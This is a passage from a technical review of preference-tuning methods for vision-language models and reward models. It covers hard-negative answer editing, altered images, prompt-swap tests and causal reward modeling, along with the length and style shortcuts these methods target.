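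Yu and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model and tested it on ten benchmarks. Average accuracy was 53.9% with GRPO, 54.6% with PAPO and 55.3% with CFPO. Starting from DAPO instead of GRPO, the figures were 55.6%, 57.2% and 58.5%. Using the average of the text tokens as the replacement, instead of the image average, erased the gain. The method made each training step take about 50% longer, partly because the intervention prevents the use of a fast implementation of attention.

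One of their examples shows the kind of error they hope to remove. The models were asked how many colours a pictured rainbow flag would have without yellow. The GRPO and PAPO models listed the seven colours of the rainbow and answered six, but the flag had only six colours to begin with. The CFPO model correctly answered five. In another example, the CFPO model gave the right number of pizza slices after an explanation that made little sense, so a correct answer did not guarantee sound reasoning from the picture.

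The new bonus rewards dependence on whatever the model already attends to, so a model that attends to the wrong part of a diagram can also earn it. Like PAPO, CFPO relies on the reward for correct answers to discourage this.

Moving the intervention inside the model did not prevent instability either. With DAPO, a weight of 0.02 caused accuracy on the training questions to fall late in the run. The best result needed a weight of 0.01 and the entropy term from PAPO. Wang, Guo and colleagues say this term keeps the model's predictions from becoming too random, while Yu and colleagues give nearly the opposite explanation, that it preserves enough variety for the model to keep exploring.

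## The view that the preference data are at fault

Researchers who blame the data think that comparing two answers to the same input is enough to keep a model dependent on that input, if the pairs are good. If the input includes a picture and the answers differ only in a fact that the picture shows, the model needs the picture to tell which answer is right. These researchers therefore build pairs in which length or style doesn't give away the preferred answer, and they usually leave the loss function unchanged.

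Length can be a very strong clue to which answer was chosen. In one set of text-only pairs in *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026), the rejected answer was longer than the chosen one at least 98% of the time, and 2.2 to 3.5 times as long on average. If the shorter answer wins in 99 pairs out of 100, a model with a fixed preference for shorter answers can reach an average loss of 0.056, compared with 0.693 for a model with no preference. In the paper's experiments, ordinary DPO made all three models worse. The length gap is a plausible cause, though not the only possible one.

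Matching the lengths may not be enough. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) examined pairs of answers from different models. Length predicted which answer was preferred in pairs from the Qwen and Gemma families but not in those from Olmo2, yet one of the Olmo2 sets gave poor results. Formatting, such as bold type and heading marks, accounted for most of the structural difference between the models' answers. The evidence that formatting caused the poor results is indirect.

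### Changing one fact in the answer

In *VAPR*, Wadhawan, Harel-Canada and colleagues (2025) built preference pairs about images using hard negatives, here rejected answers that differ from the chosen ones only in the fact that matters. They started from LLaVA-665K, a large collection of questions with good answers, and removed questions that didn't suit the method well, such as multiple-choice questions and those about text in the picture. They sorted the rest into ten kinds of task, including counting, colour and spatial relations.

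GPT-4o then received a question, its correct answer and instructions for that kind of task, and changed the relevant words to make the answer wrong. It used only the text, because the researchers consider language models more reliable with text than vision-language models are with pictures. In each pair, the original answer is the chosen response and the edited version is the rejected one. The finished dataset, VaPR, has 30,000 pairs.

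For example, GPT-4o changed "There are four planes visible in the image" to "There are six planes visible in the image". A rejected answer with a length clue might add that each plane leaves a bright white trail. One with a style clue might read "Five planes can be seen in the image".

The editor can also introduce patterns that reveal which answers are wrong. If it often wrote "six" in wrong answers and the number rarely appeared in correct ones, a model could learn to avoid "six" whatever the picture showed. For colours, counts and captions, the researchers therefore kept a list of common replacements and told GPT-4o not to reuse them. They also balanced the yes/no questions so that "yes" and "no" were correct equally often.

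*VaPR* (2025) reports a human check of 500 pairs, 97% of which met the criteria for a hard negative. The three annotators for each pair included some of the paper's authors. The two answers in a pair differ by an average of 6 word changes, compared with 30 to 97 in four older datasets. Their lengths differ by an average of 3 tokens, compared with 15 to 27 in the older datasets.

But even after editing, relative length still helps predict which answer was rejected. The rejected answer is longer in 79% of VaPR's pairs, usually by about one token, and in 76% of the pairs in POVID, one of the older datasets. The researchers do not count ties separately, so the true figure for VaPR may be lower. If 79% is correct, a fixed preference for the shorter answer could still reduce the average loss to 0.514, although a one-token difference is probably harder to learn from than a large one.

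A text-only model can test for such leaks. *HNC* (2026) describes a set of image captions automatically edited to include false details. The team trained BERT, a text-only language model, to recognize the false captions after each revision of the editing rules. With one looser set of rules, it was correct about 66% of the time. On an equal mix of true and false captions, it would score about 50% if the wording contained no clues.

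### What the edited answers gained

Wadhawan and colleagues tuned six models on VaPR with ordinary DPO. They also tried supervised training, which teaches a model to reproduce the chosen answers without using the rejected ones. The results below are for NaturalBench, which combines paired questions with paired images so a model can't do well by giving the same answer to both images.

| Model | Before | Supervised training | DPO |
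|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 12.7 | 12.2 | 14.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 14.9 | 13.7 | 18.2 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 24.3 | 15.1 | 25.7 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 30.8 | 23.7 | 32.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 25.4 | 21.2 | 26.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 32.0 | 23.8 | 32.8 |

Every model improved with DPO and got worse with supervised training, so the chosen answers alone can't explain the gains. The average relative improvement from DPO over ten benchmarks was 6.5% for the LLaVA models, 4.0% for Qwen2-VL and 1.5% for Qwen2.5-VL. LLaVA-1.5-7B gained an average of 2.3 points per benchmark, and half of its total gain came from a single test of open-ended questions.

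Performance also rose as the researchers increased the training set from 3,000 pairs to 10,000 and then 30,000, although the LLaVA models made most of their gains with the first 3,000. DPO had not improved this way with more Silkie pairs, which suggests that those pairs may have been part of the problem.

To test whether hard negatives were responsible, the researchers compared VaPR with POVID, for which GPT-4V wrote the rejected answers. During training on POVID, the model soon gave the chosen answer a higher reward than the rejected one in nearly every pair. On VaPR, the share of pairs ranked correctly rose more slowly and did not level off. The researchers attribute the difference to length and style cues in POVID. The factual errors in POVID's rejected answers may also be easier to detect from the images, which would produce the same curve. Repeating the training without images, as Wang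 and colleagues did with Silkie, would distinguish between the two explanations.

The tuned models also stopped answering "yes" too often, but some overcorrected and began to answer "no" more often than "yes" on NaturalBench, especially the larger LLaVA model. Part of what these models learned may therefore have been a new preference for "no".

The method also works when the open model Qwen3-32B replaces GPT-4o as the editor. The average length gap doubled to 6 tokens, but the tuned models kept about 99% of the performance.

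### Rejected answers written without the picture

Another way to get a useful negative is to ask the model the question with the picture hidden. Its answer shows what it would assume from language alone. For example, a model asked whether the bear in a hidden picture is white may answer that it is brown. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Multimodal Large Language Models via Noise-Aware Preference Optimization*, added such answers to RLAIF-V, an existing set of preference pairs. They also hid the question and kept the picture, which produced descriptions that did not address the user's question.

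A blind guess can be correct, since many pictured bears really are brown. Training would then count a correct answer as a bad one. To limit the damage, the researchers replaced the DPO loss on the new pairs with

$$L = \frac{1 - \sigma(m)^q}{q}$$

where $m$ is the margin and $q$ is between 0 and 1. As $q$ approaches 0 this becomes the DPO loss. The weight of a pair in training is $\sigma(m)^q\,\sigma(-m)$, so at a margin of −3 it is 0.95 for DPO but only 0.045 when $q$ is 1. Pairs that the model strongly disagrees with, which are more likely to have the wrong label, then count for little. The method adjusts $q$ during training according to the margins.

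On VLind-Bench, a test of reliance on expectations from language, LLaVA-7B scored 25.4 after DPO on the original pairs and 32.2 after DPO on the extended set. The new loss and a weighting of the three kinds of pair raised the score to 44.0. Across the same three setups, the share of descriptions with invented objects on Object HalBench fell from 32.0% to 29.0% and then to 25.7%. Better negatives helped with DPO, but more than half of the gain on each test came from the new loss and weighting.

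### What makes a good altered image

Editing the answer does not change the image, so the training data may contain no image for which the rejected answer would be correct. Altered images can fill this gap or be used in an input-contrast loss, which compares one answer under two images. Either use can introduce new shortcuts.

Suppose the reward is $c\,\big(g(y) + h(v)\big)$, where $g$ depends only on the answer and $h$ only on the picture. The DPO margin reduces to $c\,\big(g(y_w) - g(y_l)\big)$ because $h$ cancels, and the margin in the input-contrast loss reduces to $c\,\big(h(v) - h(v')\big)$ because $g$ cancels. If chosen answers have a recognizable style and altered images look damaged, $g$ and $h$ can make both differences positive. Both losses then approach zero as $c$ grows, even though the reward does not depend on whether the answer fits the picture.

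An altered image should therefore look as natural as the original. It must also make the answer wrong, or at least less well supported, because otherwise training lowers the probability of a correct answer. The methods differ in how they balance these two requirements.

Wang and colleagues got their best results with random crops of up to 20%. With these crops, 27.0% of descriptions on Object HalBench mentioned an invented object, compared with 33.7% for crops of 20% to 50%, 32.3% for a standard set of image distortions, and 40.7% for a different image chosen at random. The figure was 40.3% without the input-contrast loss, so random images did not help on this test. The researchers think random images are too easy to recognize, and that the distortions may not make the picture clearly worse.

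Feng and colleagues instead try to hide the most important part of the image. They mask 9% of the image at random, repeat this 30 times, and compare each copy with the original using CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. They use the copy that CLIP rates least similar as the altered image. But CLIP does not receive the question, so the mask may cover a large animal in the foreground when the question is about a sign behind it.

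Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Joint Multimodal Preference Optimization for Fine-Grained Visual-Textual Alignment*, used pairs of real photographs that look alike but differ in one respect, and compared them with four other kinds of altered image. The table gives the MMHalBench scores (out of 6) from the three studies. Scores are comparable only within a column.

| Altered image | mDPO study, Bunny-3B | PEA-DPO study, LLaVA-7B | JoMPO study, LLaVA-7B |
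|---|---|---|---|
| No comparison of images | 2.36 | 2.81 | 2.42 |
| Random other image | 2.81 | – | 2.35 |
| Black image | – | 2.90 | 2.39 |
| Added noise | – | – | 2.39 |
| Rotated image | – | 2.47 | – |
| 30% of blocks masked | – | 2.64 | – |
| Random crop | 2.96 | 2.69 | 2.42 |
| Important part masked | – | 3.03 | – |
| Similar photograph | – | – | 2.44 |

Cropping did best in the mDPO study, but in the PEA-DPO study it did worse than leaving out the comparison of images. The PEA-DPO result depends on the test, however. On AMBER, cropping came second, with hallucinations in 11.3% of descriptions, compared with 10.3% for masking the important part of the image and 12.3% for using black images.

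### Why the results for crops disagree

Part of the explanation may be that the two teams used different crops. Wang and colleagues describe "randomly cropping less than 20%" of the image, which could mean cutting off a small strip or keeping only a small patch. They write that the result contains insufficient visual information, which suggests they kept a small patch, but also that parts are erased, which suggests they cut off a strip. Feng and colleagues give no crop size but say their crops keep much of the original. An answer about the centre of a photograph usually remains true after a strip is cut from the edge, but not if only a corner is left.

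The losses also differ in how large a probability difference they train for. PEA-DPO's loss keeps widening the difference until the answer's average log probability per token is 4.5 higher under the true image, making each token about 90 times as likely on average. For a 20-token answer, that is a total log-probability difference of 90, whereas mDPO's loss is already close to zero at 30. If a crop leaves the evidence in place, PEA-DPO may therefore do more harm by making a correct answer unlikely, though this explanation is untested.

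The studies also used different models and answer pairs. MMHalBench has 96 questions, so a difference of 0.1 in the average is equivalent to about ten answers each moving by one grade. The scores in the JoMPO column span 0.09, which is too small a range to rank the methods with any confidence.

Two other papers support changing the image by an intermediate amount. *CHiP* (2025) reports that noise and crops worked better than black or random images. Too little noise made it unclear which image should be preferred, while too much made the altered image too easy to recognize. *MCM-DPO* (2025), on writing descriptions of images for web pages, found the best results at 700 steps of added noise and worse results with fewer or more. Crops scored higher than black images on CIDEr, which compares a description with human-written ones, but lower on three other measures of the same kind.

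### Editing one detail in the picture

Image-editing models can now change one object and leave the rest of a photograph almost untouched. *Learning from Fine-Grained Visual Discrepancies* uses such models to make hard negatives from an existing set of about 21,400 examples. The altered images in that set came from a text-to-image model, which draws a new scene from a description, so the background, lighting and style change along with the detail that matters.

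The new procedure starts by giving a vision-language model, QwenVL-Plus, the picture, the question and both answers. If the rejected answer contains an invented detail, the model plans an edit to the picture that would make the detail true. For instance, if the answer wrongly describes a blue umbrella as red, the edit turns the umbrella red. If the rejected answer has no suitable detail, the model plans to change something that the chosen answer describes correctly.

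The same model then rewrites the chosen answer to fit the planned picture, changing as few words as possible. An image editor makes the planned change to the picture. Finally, QwenVL-Plus compares the result with the plan, corrects small errors in the wording and discards failed edits. This left 19,453 examples, about 91% of the total. Each edit took 14 seconds on one graphics processor, or about 76 hours for the finished set.

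Each example contains two pictures and two answers, and each answer is right for one picture and wrong for the other. This mirrored arrangement, the same as in the example of the brown and white bears, rules out the reward $g(y) + h(v)$ described above. The older synthetic set is also mirrored, but its pictures differ in many ways. The CLIP similarity between the edited pictures and their originals averages 94.7, compared with 72.9 for the synthetic set.

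The team trained two models on each set, using DPO and four existing methods that compare images. The scores below are averages over five benchmarks. Before tuning, LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave scored 59.14 and LLaVA-OneVision 62.46.

| Method | Interleave, synthetic | Interleave, edited | OneVision, synthetic | OneVision, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 60.32 | 60.40 | 64.97 | 66.08 |
| V-DPO | 60.15 | 60.38 | 65.08 | 66.31 |
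| S-VCO | 60.81 | 61.41 | 66.00 | 66.34 |
| SymMPO | 61.50 | 62.11 | 65.88 | 66.13 |
| mDPO | 61.64 | 62.02 | 65.70 | 66.24 |

With edited pictures, every method improved slightly, by 0.08 to 0.61 points on the first model and 0.25 to 1.23 on the second. The gains are not due to the pictures alone, because the team also changed the loss for the edited set so that part of it counted only the words that describe the changed detail. Without this change, the team's own new method lost 0.25 points, about half of what it had gained from the edited set.

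The edited pairs were harder to fit, as one would expect if they contain fewer shortcuts. They also cover some kinds of error better than others. Only 828 of the edits concern relations between objects, and both models did worse on AMBER's relation questions after DPO with the edited set than after DPO with the synthetic one.

### Ranking several images

Kim and Yoon searched about 17 million real images for pairs that CLIP rates as very similar but DINOv2, a vision model trained without captions, rates as different. In one pair, a monarch butterfly on orange flowers faces left in one photograph and right in the other. They kept 5,025 pairs and had GPT-4o write, for each pair, a question and two answers that differ only where the pictures do. Nearly two thirds of the differences are in colour or in whether some feature is present.

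Their method, JoMPO, applies DPO in both directions, with each answer chosen for its own picture and rejected for the other. It also ranks three conditions for each answer: the matching picture first, no picture second and the contradicting picture last. If $s_1$, $s_2$ and $s_3$ are the answer's implicit rewards under these conditions, the ranking loss is

$$L_{\text{rank}} = -\log\left(\frac{e^{s_1}}{e^{s_1}+e^{s_2}+e^{s_3}} \cdot \frac{e^{s_2}}{e^{s_2}+e^{s_3}}\right)$$

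The first fraction is the probability that the matching picture ranks first, and the second is the probability that the no-picture condition ranks above the contradicting picture. A reward that depends only on the response is the same in all three conditions, so the loss stays at log 6, or 1.79. Rewards of 3, 0 and −3 reduce it to 0.10. Including the no-picture condition helps distinguish a picture that supports the answer from one that merely doesn't contradict it.

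On Object HalBench, 55.7% of LLaVA-7B's descriptions mentioned invented objects before tuning. Training on the new pairs reduced this to 28.3% with DPO, 26.0% with DPO plus cropped images and 12.3% with JoMPO. JoMPO training began with a supervised stage, so preference tuning may not account for the whole drop from 55.7% to 12.3%. Both of JoMPO's additions improved its MMHalBench score, which fell from 2.77 to 2.61 without the ranking, to 2.55 without the symmetry and to 2.36 without either. However, JoMPO lowered accuracy on ScienceQA, where many questions depend more on knowledge than on pictures, from 68.5% to 63.7%.

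### Whether altered images count as better data

mDPO seems to contradict the data view, since it improved on DPO using the same 10,000 answer pairs. But it also added altered images, which are new training data. Wang and colleagues' own comparison supports this reply. With the loss fixed, small crops gave much better results on Object HalBench than random images.

The reply has limits. On MMHalBench, mDPO gained three quarters as much from random images as from crops, so the loss helped there even with poor negatives. Plain DPO could not have used the crops, because a crop comes with no correct answer of its own.

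An edited picture does come with its own answer, so DPO can train on it directly. This allows a fairer comparison of better data with a better loss, and the results differ between the two models in *Learning from Fine-Grained Visual Discrepancies*. On LLaVA-OneVision, DPO with edited pictures scored 66.08, about the same as the best of the four other methods with synthetic pictures, which scored 66.00. On LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave, DPO with edited pictures scored 60.40, while mDPO with synthetic pictures scored 61.64.

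mDPO's advantage over DPO also depends on the answer pairs. When Zhang and colleagues trained LLaVA-7B on the original RLAIF-V pairs, mDPO produced more descriptions with invented objects on Object HalBench than DPO did, 35.3% against 32.0%, though it did slightly better on AMBER and MMHalBench. On VLind-Bench it scored 0.4, almost the same as the untuned model's zero, while DPO scored 25.4. The gap was much smaller for the 13-billion-parameter model, at 16.9 for mDPO and 21.2 for DPO.

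## The view that the reward model is at fault

Many developers still train a separate reward model to guide reinforcement learning, pick the best of several sampled answers, or label pairs for DPO. In each case the language model learns to produce what the reward model scores highly, so some researchers look for the fault in the reward model. If the reward doesn't depend on the prompt, training won't teach the language model to use it.

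Even then, the language model can still use the prompt because its reference model does. But if $\beta$ is small, the same few high-scoring answers dominate under every prompt. Picking the best of several samples is safer because the candidates come from a model that received the prompt, so they are mostly relevant to it.

### Swapping the prompts

Mao and colleagues tested QRM-Llama3-8B, an openly available reward model, on two of the datasets used to train it. They calculated each pair's margin under its own prompt, then kept both answers and replaced the prompt with others drawn at random from the dataset. The new margins still centred on the original values, which suggests that the margins depended mostly on the answers.

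The test used pairs the model had already seen in training, where memorized preferences are likely to be strongest. Margins on new pairs might depend more on the prompt.

### Splitting the margin in two

Mao and colleagues then measure how much of each margin is response-only. For a given pair of answers, they write the margin under prompt $x$ as

$$m(x) = m_{\text{prompt}}(x) + m_{\text{resp}}$$

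where $m_{\text{resp}}$ is the same for every prompt. This alone does not fix the split, since any constant could move from one part to the other. They settle it by requiring that

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \mid y_1, y_2}\Big(\sigma\big(m(x) - m_{\text{resp}}\big)\Big) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

Once the response-only part is removed, the remaining preference must favour neither of these two answers on average over the prompts that might have come with them.

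In the two-bears example, a model favoured "brown" by 3 for a brown bear and by 2.45 for a white one. If the two pictures are equally likely, the condition gives a response-only part of 2.73, leaving 0.27 for the brown bear and −0.27 for the white one.

The one-half condition comes from information theory. Mao and colleagues require the prompt-related preference to share no information with the model's average preference across prompts. They also require the response-only preference to carry no information about the prompt. A useless split can meet both requirements. If one part is infinitely positive and the other infinitely negative, the preferences never vary and so carry no information. They therefore look for the split whose prompt-related preference varies most, and prove that the one-half condition achieves this.

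Averaging the rewards themselves would be simpler but can mislead. Suppose answer A has a reward of a million under one prompt in a thousand and zero under the rest, while answer B has zero under that prompt and 1 under the rest. A's average reward is 1,000 and B's is 0.999, although B is better under 99.9% of prompts. The Bradley-Terry model also allows rewards to shift by a different constant for each prompt, so rewards from different prompts are not on a common scale.

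A binary search finds $m_{\text{resp}}$ without training another model. It works because the average in the condition falls steadily as $m_{\text{resp}}$ rises. The search first tries the midpoint of the full range of possible margins. If the average there is above one half, the true value is higher, so the search keeps the upper half. Otherwise it keeps the lower half. It repeats these steps until the range is narrow enough.

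The harder step is deciding which prompts might have come with the answers. If the developers generated the answers with their own model, they can weight each prompt by how likely the model was to produce both answers in response to it. For other datasets, Mao and colleagues give the original prompt a fixed weight $p$ and divide the remaining weight equally among randomly chosen prompts.

The size of the response-only part depends heavily on $p$. A preference with a margin of 3 under the original prompt and zero under every other prompt is about as prompt-dependent as a preference can be, but its response-only part is 0.20 if $p$ is 0.1, 1.50 if $p$ is 0.5 and 2.80 if $p$ is 0.9. The split is therefore more useful for ranking pairs than for stating how much of a reward is response-only.

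### Training first on pairs with a small response-only margin

Mao and colleagues use the split only to decide which pairs to train on and when. At each step, they calculate the response-only margin (chosen answer minus rejected) of each sampled pair. They train on the pairs below a threshold and return the others to the pool, each a limited number of times. To adjust the threshold as the model changes, they use a clustering algorithm to divide each batch into small and large margins, then take a moving average of the recent dividing points.

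A negative response-only margin means the model favours the rejected answer regardless of the prompt, so training on that pair corrects a bias. If the margin is large and positive, the model already favours the preferred answer without the prompt. Further training on that pair would either do little, because the gradient is already small, or strengthen the bias towards that answer.

They first tried the method on SHP, a public preference dataset, using a reward model with 1 billion parameters. They selected pairs so that the longer answer was the preferred one 80% of the time. With ordinary training, the model scored 50.6% on RewardBench, which tests whether reward models pick the better of two answers in chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning. Guessing would score about 50%. The new training order raised the score to 55.8%.

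Another experiment added a reversed copy of some pairs. Each copy's prompt ended by asking for the longest or shortest possible answer, whichever made the originally rejected answer the right choice. As with the mirrored bears, a response-only reward cannot fit both a pair and its reversed copy. Even so, ordinary training produced a largely response-only reward that favoured the originally rejected answers. Mao and colleagues think this happened because the reversed copies, which length alone decides, are easier to learn. RewardBench accuracy was 46.4%, compared with 52.0% for training on the original pairs alone. Training in the new order raised it to 51.6%. Mirrored data may therefore be less protective in practice than the loss calculation for the bears suggests.

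On 300,000 ordinary preference pairs, the new order raised RewardBench accuracy from 72% to 82% for a reward model based on Llama-3-8B, and from 66% to 75% for one based on Mistral-7B. These are averages of three runs, with standard deviations of 1 to 3 points. The gains do not directly show that the reward models depend more on their prompts.

The method does not carry over to DPO's implicit reward, which is based on the ratio of two models' probabilities. Mao and colleagues consider that ratio too unstable when an answer doesn't belong to its prompt.

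### Whether a stable margin is an error

A random prompt often gives no reason to prefer either answer. If two answers about the history of tacos are placed under a question about tax law, neither is useful, but a person forced to choose might still pick the more accurate one. A reward model that does the same has not obviously made a mistake. Mao and colleagues describe the swapped prompts as "also meaningful queries", but a meaningful prompt can still be irrelevant to both answers.

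Some response-only preferences are correct. An abusive answer full of invented facts is worse than a polite, accurate one under almost any prompt, so a good reward model should have a large response-only margin for that pair. The training rule would postpone that pair along with pairs decided by length.

The swap test is still good evidence of where a preference comes from. To show that the preference is wrong, researchers need prompts that should reverse it, such as the requests for a long or short answer, where the ordinary reward model did fail.

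### Borrowing answers from other prompts

In *RRM* (short for "robust reward model"), Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) had already proposed using mismatched prompts to measure bias. Their method also treats a tie as the correct label when neither answer was written for the prompt.

They take each prompt with its two answers and add four answers from two other examples. The six answers form 15 pairs, one of which is the original. Eight pairs contain one of the prompt's own answers and one borrowed answer, and the prompt's own answer is marked as preferred even if labellers had originally rejected it. The remaining six pairs contain only borrowed answers and are marked as ties.

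Most of the new pairs are too easy to be useful, so Liu and colleagues scored a random half of them with an ordinary reward model and kept those where its predicted probability was wrong by at least 0.2. Adding these to the original 700,000 pairs gave 2.4 million. In the original data, the chosen answer was longer about 60% of the time. Borrowing answers from other prompts balanced the lengths, because a long answer that won under its own prompt now loses under others.

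RewardBench accuracy for a model based on Gemma-2-9B rose from 80.6% to 84.2%. Accuracy on difficult chat rose from 51.5% to 65.6%, but accuracy on reasoning fell from 94.6% to 90.6%. Liu and colleagues suggest that response-only clues matter less in mathematics and code.

They also used each reward model to label pairs for DPO. The tuned model's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 33.5% with the ordinary reward model and 52.5% with RRM. With ODIN, an earlier method that removes only length bias, it was 48.3%, so ODIN achieved more than three quarters of RRM's gain. Much of RRM's benefit to the language model may therefore come from correcting a preference for long answers.

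The ties contributed little. Without them, the win rate was 51.7% and the MT-Bench score rose slightly, from 8.31 to 8.44. The pairs in which a relevant answer beats an irrelevant one seem to account for most of the effect.

Liu and colleagues argue that these labels remove any direct effect of response-only features on the preference. But a reward can fit all the labels and still judge relevant answers by length. Let $T(x,y)$ be 1 if the answer is on the prompt's topic and 0 otherwise, and consider

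$$r(x,y) = T(x,y)\,\big(C + c\,g(y)\big)$$

where $g$ increases with length and $C$ is large. Relevant answers beat borrowed ones because of $C$, and two borrowed answers tie at zero. If the chosen answer is longer in the original pair, $c\,g(y)$ gets that right too. This reward depends on the prompt, but only for its topic. Prompts on the same topic that call for different answers would be a stricter test, and random borrowing rarely supplies them.

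### Editing the answers

Crome (causally robust reward modeling) combines mismatched prompts with edited answers. In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2026) first ask a language model which qualities, such as accuracy or conciseness, matter for a particular question. The model then rewrites an answer to improve or worsen one of those qualities. After checking that the edit worked, the researchers use the better version as the chosen answer and the worse one as the rejected answer.

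A rewrite can change other features as well. In one example, making an answer about the causes of global warming more accurate also made it longer, because it now explained how greenhouse gases trap heat. To make the reward model less likely to learn such side effects, Srivastava and colleagues also place pairs of answers under an unrelated question and label them as ties. In one of these pairs, both answers discuss the themes of a Renaissance comedy, while the question is about RS232 and RS485, two standards for connecting electronic devices.

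The edited pairs address a weakness of RRM by giving the reward model more practice at comparing relevant answers. But they mainly teach it which qualities to reward. A more accurate account of global warming is a better answer to many questions, so the model could learn to prefer it without relying on the exact question. Srivastava and colleagues report improvements over earlier methods on RewardBench of up to 5.3% overall, 12.4% in safety and 7.1% in reasoning.

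*DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) edits only the surface of the chosen answer and leaves the prompt and the rejected answer unchanged. It uses simple rules to remove headings and bullet points, cut repetition and tone down confident or flattering phrases. For mathematics and code, the edited version must keep every number and most of the original wording. If the margin changes a lot, the reward model was probably relying on presentation.

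The method gives such pairs less weight in training. The weight is

$$w = \max(0.1,\; 1 - s)$$

where $s$ is the average change in the margin, plus a penalty if the edit makes the rejected answer win. If removing the formatting reduces a margin from 2 to 1.6, $s$ is 0.4 and the pair keeps 60% of its weight. A change of 0.9 or more leaves it with 10%.

DynaCF recalculates these weights throughout training, which proved essential for a reward model based on Qwen3-4B. With ordinary training, the model scored 69.0% on RM-Bench, a test that varies the style of the answers as well as their correctness. Weights fixed before training lowered the score to 66.4%, while updated weights raised it to 73.1%. The largest gain was on the Hard part of the test, where the wrong answer often looks more polished. The model's accuracy there rose from 41.3% to 50.0%, which is still no better than guessing. The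 8-billion-parameter version improved from 49.8% to 54.4% on the same part.

Training on the edited answers as additional preference pairs worked less well. The average over three benchmarks was 74.9% when the edits only set the weights, and 73.8% when the extra pairs also contributed substantially to the loss. Mao and colleagues similarly criticize RRM, arguing that training on artificial, mismatched pairs can disturb preferences that people actually expressed. They use mismatched prompts only for measurement.

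| Method | What changes | What stays the same | How training uses the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mao and colleagues' | The prompt | Both answers | Decides which pairs to train on first |
| RRM | One or both answers, borrowed from other prompts | The prompt | Adds pairs with a winner or a tie |
| Crome, edited pairs | One quality of an answer | The prompt | Adds pairs with a winner |
| Crome, neutral pairs | The prompt | Both answers | Adds ties |
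| DynaCF | The style of the chosen answer | The prompt and the rejected answer | Sets the weight of the original pair |

Changing the prompt tests whether a preference depends on the question, while changing the answer tests which features of the answer it depends on. A reward model could pass DynaCF's test by scoring factual accuracy without using the question, or satisfy RRM's labels by filtering out off-topic answers and scoring the rest by length.

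Style can also be part of what the user asked for. If a prompt requests a numbered list, removing the numbers makes the answer worse, and a reward model should lower the answer's score. DynaCF would reduce the weight of that pair anyway, because its editing rules do not depend on the request.

### Separating features inside the reward model

Another approach leaves the preference pairs unchanged. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, divide the reward model's internal representation into two parts and calculate the reward from only one. Training discourages the other part from containing anything that predicts the preference, so that it holds only irrelevant features. The researchers report better accuracy and less sensitivity to length and flattery.

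However, the model cannot learn from the labels alone which features are irrelevant. If longer answers usually win, length predicts the preference, so the training objective favors keeping information about length in the part that sets the reward. Any reduction in length bias must then come from limits on how much information that part can hold, or from other details of the training.

### Guessing the prompt from the answer

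CARP, or causal alignment framework through response-to-prompt prediction, adds a signal that does not come from the preference labels. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) starts from the idea that a good answer should reveal what the user asked. CARP trains a decoder to reconstruct the prompt from the answer and uses the decoder's error to adjust the reward model's training.

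The decoder works with numerical representations instead of words. Llama-3-8B turns the prompt into a vector $x$. A second network, a sparse autoencoder, describes the answer by a short list of active features $u$. The decoder is a linear map from these features to the prompt's vector, and its squared error is the score:

$$s = \|Lu + b - x\|^2$$

A lower score means that the answer gives a better indication of the prompt.

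Lu and colleagues trained the decoder on 20,000 prompts with four answers each, three of them from different large language models. Answers to the same prompt share its subject but differ in length and tone, so the differences should average out. Their proof that this works assumes that an answer's representation is the sum of two independent parts, one due to the user's intention and one due to style. This assumption is only approximate because real prompts often influence style, as when a programming question calls for a block of code.

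The score is closely related to PMI, which is symmetrical, so an answer makes its prompt more likely by the same factor as the prompt makes the answer more likely. If the decoder's errors follow a bell curve of fixed width, the rejected answer's score minus the chosen answer's is proportional to the difference in their PMI with the prompt's vector. CARP thus gives a reward model a rough version of the quantity that Feng and colleagues isolate for pictures.

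To test the decoder, Lu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini rewrite 300 chosen answers to be longer or more flattering without changing the facts. The original answer had a lower error than the rewrite in 87.7% of cases. When training used only one answer per prompt, the figure was 79.3%, and using four times as many prompts raised it only to 83.3%.

The decoder favoured the chosen answer over the rejected one 48.7% of the time, about what guessing would give. Lu and colleagues see this as a strength because the score adds information instead of repeating the labels. It also means that both answers in a typical pair reveal the prompt about equally well, so the score rarely identifies the better one. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the score may favour an answer that is on topic but wrong.

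### How the error changes training

CARP adds the difference between the two scores to the margin in the usual loss:

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(m + k\,(s_w - s_l)\big)$$

Here $s_w$ and $s_l$ are the scores of the chosen and rejected answers, and $k$ sets the strength of the adjustment. Suppose the margin is 1, which ordinarily gives a pair a gradient weight of 0.27. The weight rises to 0.73 if the chosen answer reveals the prompt better and the adjustment is −2, and falls to 0.05 if the rejected answer does and the adjustment is +2. At the optimum, the learned reward equals the ordinary reward minus $k$ times the score.

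The adjustment needs an exception for safety training. A good reply to a dangerous request is often a refusal, which may contain little about what the user asked, while a harmful reply stays closely on topic. Lu and colleagues therefore switch off the adjustment when the chosen answer's score exceeds the rejected answer's by more than 0.005, which happens in about 7% of pairs.

CARP lowered safety accuracy for the reward model based on Gemma-2-2B. On the safety part of RewardBench, the model scored 83.2% with ordinary training. With CARP, it scored 65.7% at a threshold of 1, which applies the adjustment almost everywhere, and 79.1% at the threshold of 0.005. Safety accuracy also fell slightly for the 9-billion-parameter model, from 89.7% to 88.2%.

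The adjustment is also very strong. With $k$ at 64,000, the value for the larger model, a score difference of 0.005 changes the margin by 320, and one of 0.00005 changes it by 3.2. Since 7% of pairs exceed the threshold in one direction, many others probably have differences large enough to outweigh the margin. CARP may therefore act mostly as a filter, training at full strength on pairs where the decoder agrees with the labellers and hardly at all on most pairs where it disagrees.

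### What CARP and its rivals achieved

Overall accuracy on RewardBench, counting every pair equally, rose from 83.22% to 86.83% for the 9-billion-parameter model. Lu and colleagues chose $k$ by its results on the same benchmark, so the gain is probably somewhat overstated. For the 2-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose from 72.5% to 74.5%, but their version of RRM reached 75.5%.

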